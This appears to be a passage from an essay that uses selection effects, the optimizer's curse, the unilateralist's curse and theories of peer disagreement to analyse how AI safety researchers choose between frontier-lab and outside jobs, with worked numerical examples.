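Leaving easy worlds aside, a share of 0.40 makes the lab job worth 2.4 in a million and the outside job 3.2 in a million, so each recruit gives up 0.8 in a million. Together the recruits give up about 9 percent of what the thousand researchers could have achieved. They don't notice the loss, because at their own average estimate the lab job looks worth about 4.2 in a million.

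A researcher who knows this can correct for it by moving her estimate towards the group's average. If everybody moves halfway, someone who started at 0.50 ends at 0.45 and stays out. Only the roughly 21 percent who started above 0.52 still join, and the loss falls to about 5 percent. Moving all the way would be even better in this example, because the errors of a thousand people nearly cancel out. Moving halfway is right only for someone with good reason to give her own judgement as much weight as everybody else's combined.

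Selection can also keep people out of the labs when they should join:

| Workable share on the pooled evidence | Proportion who join a lab | Average estimate in labs | Average estimate outside | Who is in the wrong place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 34% | 0.56 | 0.32 | the 34% who joined |
| 0.46 | 50% | 0.58 | 0.34 | nobody, as the jobs are equally good |
| 0.52 | 66% | 0.60 | 0.36 | the 34% who stayed out |

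From the top row to the bottom row, the pooled figure rises by 12 points, but the average inside the labs rises by only 4. A journalist who polled lab staff would therefore learn little about how encouraging the evidence is. She would learn more from the share of researchers who accept lab offers, which nearly doubles, but only if most researchers had roughly the same break-even point.

People who stay outside may also overrate what they can do there. Suppose everyone agrees on a workable share of 0.50, which makes the lab job worth 3.5 and the outside job 3.0, but they disagree about capability restraint. Let gH be the good an outside job does in near-hopeless worlds. The pooled estimate of gH is 4 in a million, and individual estimates vary around it with a standard deviation of 2. Anyone who puts gH above 5 takes the outside job. About 31 percent do, and their average estimate is 6.3.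 They are as mistaken as the lab recruits in the first example, though neither group is biased.

### Why people tend to choose what they overrate

The economist Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, studied this effect among rational people with different priors, the probabilities they start from before seeing evidence. Each person chooses the action she thinks is most likely to succeed. She may overestimate the chances of some actions and underestimate others, and she is more likely to choose one she overestimated. She therefore tends to be too optimistic about her own choice, and she thinks people who chose differently are too optimistic about theirs.

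Van den Steen shows that such people will also credit their successes to their choice of action and blame their failures on outside causes. An alignment researcher might credit her lab's methods when a model behaves well, and blame competitors for rushing the lab when one behaves badly. A campaigner might credit the movement for a pause and blame lobbyists when it ends. Both could sound vain or defensive, but Van den Steen derives this pattern without assuming either trait, so it is poor evidence that either person is biased.

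A single person comparing several options has the same problem. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, imagine three options that are all worth zero, with estimates that are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking option will have an estimated value of 0.85 on average, so whoever picks it should expect to be disappointed. With two options, such as a lab offer and an outside offer, the figure is 0.56. The expected disappointment shrinks when one option is much better than the rest, because errors then seldom change which option looks best. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some figures from a faulty simulation, but this pattern remained.

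Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior, so that the least reliable estimates move the most. Suppose a researcher's prior is that either kind of job is worth 3 in a million. She estimates the lab job at 5 and the outside job at 6, but the second estimate is much less reliable because it depends on what several governments will do. If she moves the lab estimate halfway back to 3 and the outside estimate three quarters of the way, they become 4 and 3.75, and the lab job is now slightly better. If the lab estimate had been the less reliable one and the adjustments were swapped, the corrected estimates would be 3.5 and 4.5, and the outside job would still be better.

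People don't seem to make this correction unprompted. In The Dartmouth's *Q&A with Tuck School of Business professor Daniel Feiler* (2017), Feiler describes research with Jordan Tong and Anastasia Ivantsova. They found that the more uncertain people are about their options, the more likely they are to overestimate the one they choose. The selection example shows the same pattern. If the estimates scattered by only 0.05 instead of 0.15, about 12 percent of researchers would join a lab, and their average estimate would be 0.48. Estimates of how hard alignment is probably scatter much more than that.

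### When one person can act for everyone

Errors like these can do far more harm when a single person's decision is enough. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take some action that affects everyone, such as publishing the recipe for a dangerous virus. All of them want what is best for everybody, and each acts if she thinks the benefits exceed the harm. If each has a probability p of wrongly thinking so, the probability that at least one of N people acts is

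1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the action is harmful enough that a member would have to overestimate its value by at least one standard deviation to think it worthwhile. The chance p that a given member makes this mistake is about 16 percent. The most optimistic member in effect decides for the whole group, so the chance that someone acts is about 50 percent with four people and 82 percent with ten.

Choosing a job is different because each hire adds a little to the harm or the good, and no single hire triggers a catastrophe. In the selection example, 34 percent of researchers join the labs by mistake whether there are ten researchers or ten thousand, and the loss from each mistake is only 0.8 in a million. Founding a new frontier lab is much closer to what Bostrom and colleagues describe. If twenty groups have the money and skill to found one, and nineteen decide against it because another competitor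 would make the race more dangerous, the twentieth can still found one.

Labs also have limited vacancies, which makes job choice somewhat more like the unilateralist's curse. Suppose the labs have 50 safety posts for the thousand researchers. About 340 are willing to join, or 210 if everyone moves their estimate halfway to the average, so the labs can fill every post either way. More caution among the researchers would then change who gets the posts without reducing the number filled. If only the 50 most hopeful researchers were willing to join, their average estimate would be about 0.71, and the labs' safety teams would be much more optimistic than the field.

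Bostrom and colleagues also discuss "spoilers", people who can each block something that needs everyone's cooperation. The error is then reversed, because the member who thinks least of the plan can stop it. A voluntary pause among frontier labs is an example. Four companies may think a pause is worthwhile, but if the fifth disagrees and keeps training, the others will find it hard to hold back. Even if all five care only about the common good, they will pause less often than they should.

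One remedy is for each person to ask what the action would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful, since her decision makes a difference only in that case. In one model, the action's true value and people's errors in estimating it vary equally. With two people, each should act only if her estimate is above neutral by about half a standard deviation, and with four people, by about one. A group thinking of founding a lab should apply this extra margin. Somebody choosing between two ordinary jobs only needs to correct her own estimate, without the margin, because her choice has an effect whatever the others do.

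*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted alone have often done good, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that people may remember the successes better, and that strong deference to authority may have held back too many independent acts in the past. Coxon's public warning is more like Ellsberg's leak than Coxon's change of job is, since one such post was enough to start a national argument. Anyone who thinks lab employees are generally too reluctant to speak out should be glad that the least reluctant one can do it alone.

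### Whose average?

A researcher who wants to move towards the group's average has to decide who belongs to the group. In the selection example, a vote of all thousand researchers would go 66% to 34% against taking a lab job, which is the right answer on the pooled evidence. A vote of only those in the labs would be unanimously in favor. Bostrom and colleagues noticed a similar problem with limiting a vote on an action to those able to take it. Some people may be unable to take it only because they had already decided it was a bad idea and so never acquired the means.

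Suppose a researcher joins a lab with an estimate of 0.47, just above the break-even point, and sensibly gives her new colleagues' views some weight. Their average is 0.56. If she moves halfway towards it, her estimate rises to 0.515. The pooled evidence would have lowered it to 0.40, below break-even, and she would have left the lab. Her mistake is treating her colleagues as a fair sample of informed opinion, when they joined because they were hopeful. A doubtful newcomer to a campaign for a halt would make the same mistake in reverse. In the previous comparison of jobs and beliefs, such a shift would count as a job changing a belief, even though neither pay nor a wish to fit in caused it.

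Employers have reasons to encourage such agreement. *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)* (Van den Steen, 2010) traces shared beliefs in a firm to three causes: the firm screens applicants, people choose firms that suit them, and managers direct what employees learn together. People like to work with others who share their assumptions because they trust those colleagues to make the right decisions. In the working-paper version, Van den Steen argues that firms, judged from outside, invest too much in such uniformity on average. At a frontier lab, it could do serious harm. If the staff who decide whether test results are good enough to train a larger model all joined because they were hopeful, the people most likely to doubt those results work somewhere else.

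### Could they talk until they agree?

One might expect honest, reasonable researchers to compare notes and reach the same estimate. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) shows that under certain conditions they must. If two people have the same priors and their current estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal, even if the two have seen quite different evidence. Common knowledge means that both people know the estimates, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Aumann thought that two people would reach common knowledge if they told each other their estimates and trusted each other.

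In one of his examples, two people know nothing about how a coin is weighted. Each tosses it once in private. One gets heads and the other gets tails. The first person, using the standard rule for this situation, puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the second puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

Agreement takes longer if they may have made different numbers of tosses. Someone who got three heads and a tail would also say 2/3, so the figure alone is no longer enough to tell how much evidence is behind it. Each may at first give more weight to her own tosses. But if they keep announcing their revised estimates, they learn a little more from each announcement, and the theorem implies that they will eventually agree.

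Two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree, as another of Aumann's examples shows. I have replaced his abstract symbols with playing cards. Somebody draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4. Ruth learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Sam learns only whether it is the 4. Both estimate the chance that it is a 1 or a 4. The card is in fact the 1, so Ruth says 1/2, and Sam, who has ruled out only the 4, says 1/3.

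Each could have predicted the other's answer before hearing it, and they still disagree. But Sam can't be sure that Ruth could predict his answer, because if the card were the 3, she would think he might have seen the 4. Once Sam announces 1/3, everybody knows that the card isn't the 4. If Ruth still says 1/2, Sam can tell she saw that the card was low, because if it were high, she would now know it was the 3 and say zero. He then changes his answer to 1/2 as well. So two researchers who have read each other's published risk estimates could learn more by discussing them and saying whether they have changed their minds.

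In "Are Disagreements Honest?", quoted in Econlib (2015), Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson argue from Aumann's theorem that another person's opinion summarizes everything she knows, so learning it should remove any disagreement due to different information. They admit that Aumann needed many strong assumptions. The philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, lists four that Aumann left partly unstated. For example, it must be common knowledge that both people revise their beliefs by the rules of probability and never take in anything false as evidence, but nobody in AI safety could be sure that an opponent meets both conditions.

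When two people keep disagreeing, then, they started from different priors, they have evidence they haven't managed to share, or at least one of them has made a reasoning mistake or suspects the other of one. Whether sorting is sound depends on which of these explains the disagreement.

If researchers' risk estimates differ because of evidence they haven't shared, sorting makes poor use of what the field knows. A lab researcher may have seen confidential test results, and a policy researcher may have heard what senators say in private. Both would choose better if they could exchange this information. Where they can't, each should still treat the other's estimate as a sign of what the other has seen. If the estimates differ because of faulty reasoning, the researchers' different choices reflect only that error, and at least one of them may be in the wrong job.

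Different priors are the hardest case. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. If he is right, the pooled figure of 0.40 applies to everyone, and those who sort themselves around it are making errors. If he is wrong, an optimist and a pessimist may share all their evidence and both be rational, with no single pooled figure. Each then chooses correctly by her own standards, though she must think the other is wasting her career or doing harm with it. Aumann saw that his theorem might count against Harsanyi, since people who respect each other do disagree strongly about probabilities. He didn't consider this conclusive, because such people may suspect each other of systematic errors, such as ignoring unpleasant information.

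Labs and their critics have published many of their arguments, yet people such as Leike and Soares remain far apart. This suggests that the main cause of the disagreement is a difference in priors or reasoning, rather than unshared evidence. It is very difficult to tell which from the outside.

Sorting by talent is better justified than sorting by estimates of the workable share. That share is the same for everyone, so estimates of 0.30 and 0.60 can't both match the pooled evidence, if such evidence exists. But one researcher can be twice as good as another at running experiments on large models. If each knows her own abilities and they choose different jobs for that reason, they don't disagree about anything.

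### Whether to give way to an equal

Philosophers disagree about how a person should respond when an epistemic peer, someone equally intelligent and well informed, disagrees with her. David Christensen, who takes the conciliatory side, gives the example of two friends dividing a restaurant bill in their heads. They are equally good at arithmetic, but one makes each share $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident and consider the other's answer about as likely to be right as her own. Adam Elga defends a similar position, the equal weight view. He thinks each friend should ask how likely she would have thought she was to be right if they disagreed, before she knew either answer. If the two are peers, that probability is about one half.

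Thomas Kelly defends a steadfast position, arguing that what a person should believe depends primarily on the evidence, and that someone who has judged it correctly doesn't lose her justification because a peer has judged it badly. If peers who disagree always had to split the difference, the one who reasoned correctly would end up no better justified than the one who made a mistake. In later work he accepts that a peer's opinion is also evidence, but only part of the total evidence, which may still favor one side.

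Suppose a researcher with a workable share of 0.55 has a friend, equally able and well informed, who says 0.35. If they give each other's estimates equal weight, both move to about 0.45. With the same talents, both should then work outside the labs, and the sorting disappears. If Kelly is right, the one who read the evidence better should largely keep her estimate, and the other should move towards it. But each is likely to think she read it better, so in practice they may both keep their estimates and take different jobs. Kelly can correctly reply that a principle may be right even when people find it hard to apply to themselves, but that doesn't help the researcher decide which offer to accept.

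Elga himself thinks that real disputes are often messier than disputes over a restaurant bill. His example is abortion. People who disagree about it usually also disagree about many connected moral and factual questions, so they may not regard each other as peers on the subject. People on opposite sides of the alignment dispute likewise tend to disagree about whether good audit results mean much, whether AI systems could do alignment research, and whether governments would enforce a halt. Each side could use its answers to these questions to dismiss the other's judgement.

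If everybody judged other people's reliability by their own side of a dispute, nobody would learn anything from an important disagreement. Christensen recommends that people judge one another's reliability on grounds independent of the dispute. For alignment researchers, this might mean comparing their records at forecasting how models behave.

Averaging two estimates can also give a different answer from pooling the evidence behind them. If two people who know nothing about a coin each toss it four times and get four heads, each will put the chance of heads on the next toss at 5/6. Averaging their estimates still gives 5/6, but if they both saw all eight tosses, they would put the chance at 9/10. Similarly, two researchers who start at 0.50 and each reach 0.40 from separate evidence may find that their combined evidence supports an estimate below 0.40. To find out, they would need to share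 their reasons as well as their numbers.

### Believing one thing and working on another

A researcher may defer to her field about what to believe and still want to work from her own view of the problem. Suppose she thinks a method for reading a model's internal workings has a 30 percent chance of succeeding, and the rest of the field thinks it has a 10 percent chance. She might accept 10 percent as the best estimate, and refuse any bet that assumes a higher chance, but still spend her career on the method. A method with a 10 percent chance is probably worth somebody's time, and a person who can see how it might work will do it better than one who can't. Also, if everybody worked on the most popular idea and it was wrong, the field would find out much too late.

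This is a good reply when the worst outcome is that she wastes her own time. It works less well for choosing between a lab and an outside job, because acceleration harms other people whether or not her view was right. She can reasonably use the group's estimate to decide where to work and her own to decide what to work on once she is there.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite for unilateral acts, with the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Under their rule, a researcher who estimates 0.55 may keep believing and stating that figure, but she acts on the group's judgement. Stating it helps other people, who need her estimate to work out the average. If each researcher adjusted her estimate to the average before announcing it, people would mistake repetition for independent agreement. She can avoid this confusion by giving two figures, the one her own reasoning supports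 and the one she holds after taking other people's views into account.

Some research can only be done inside a lab, so she has to decide where to work and what to work on together. With the invented numbers and a workable share of 0.40, the lab job becomes the better one if her research there would add more than 12 in a million in workable worlds, compared with the standard figure of 10. Many people could persuade themselves that they are 20 percent better suited to a job than the average candidate. Those who overrate their fit are the most likely to apply, so she should discount her estimate of her own fit too.
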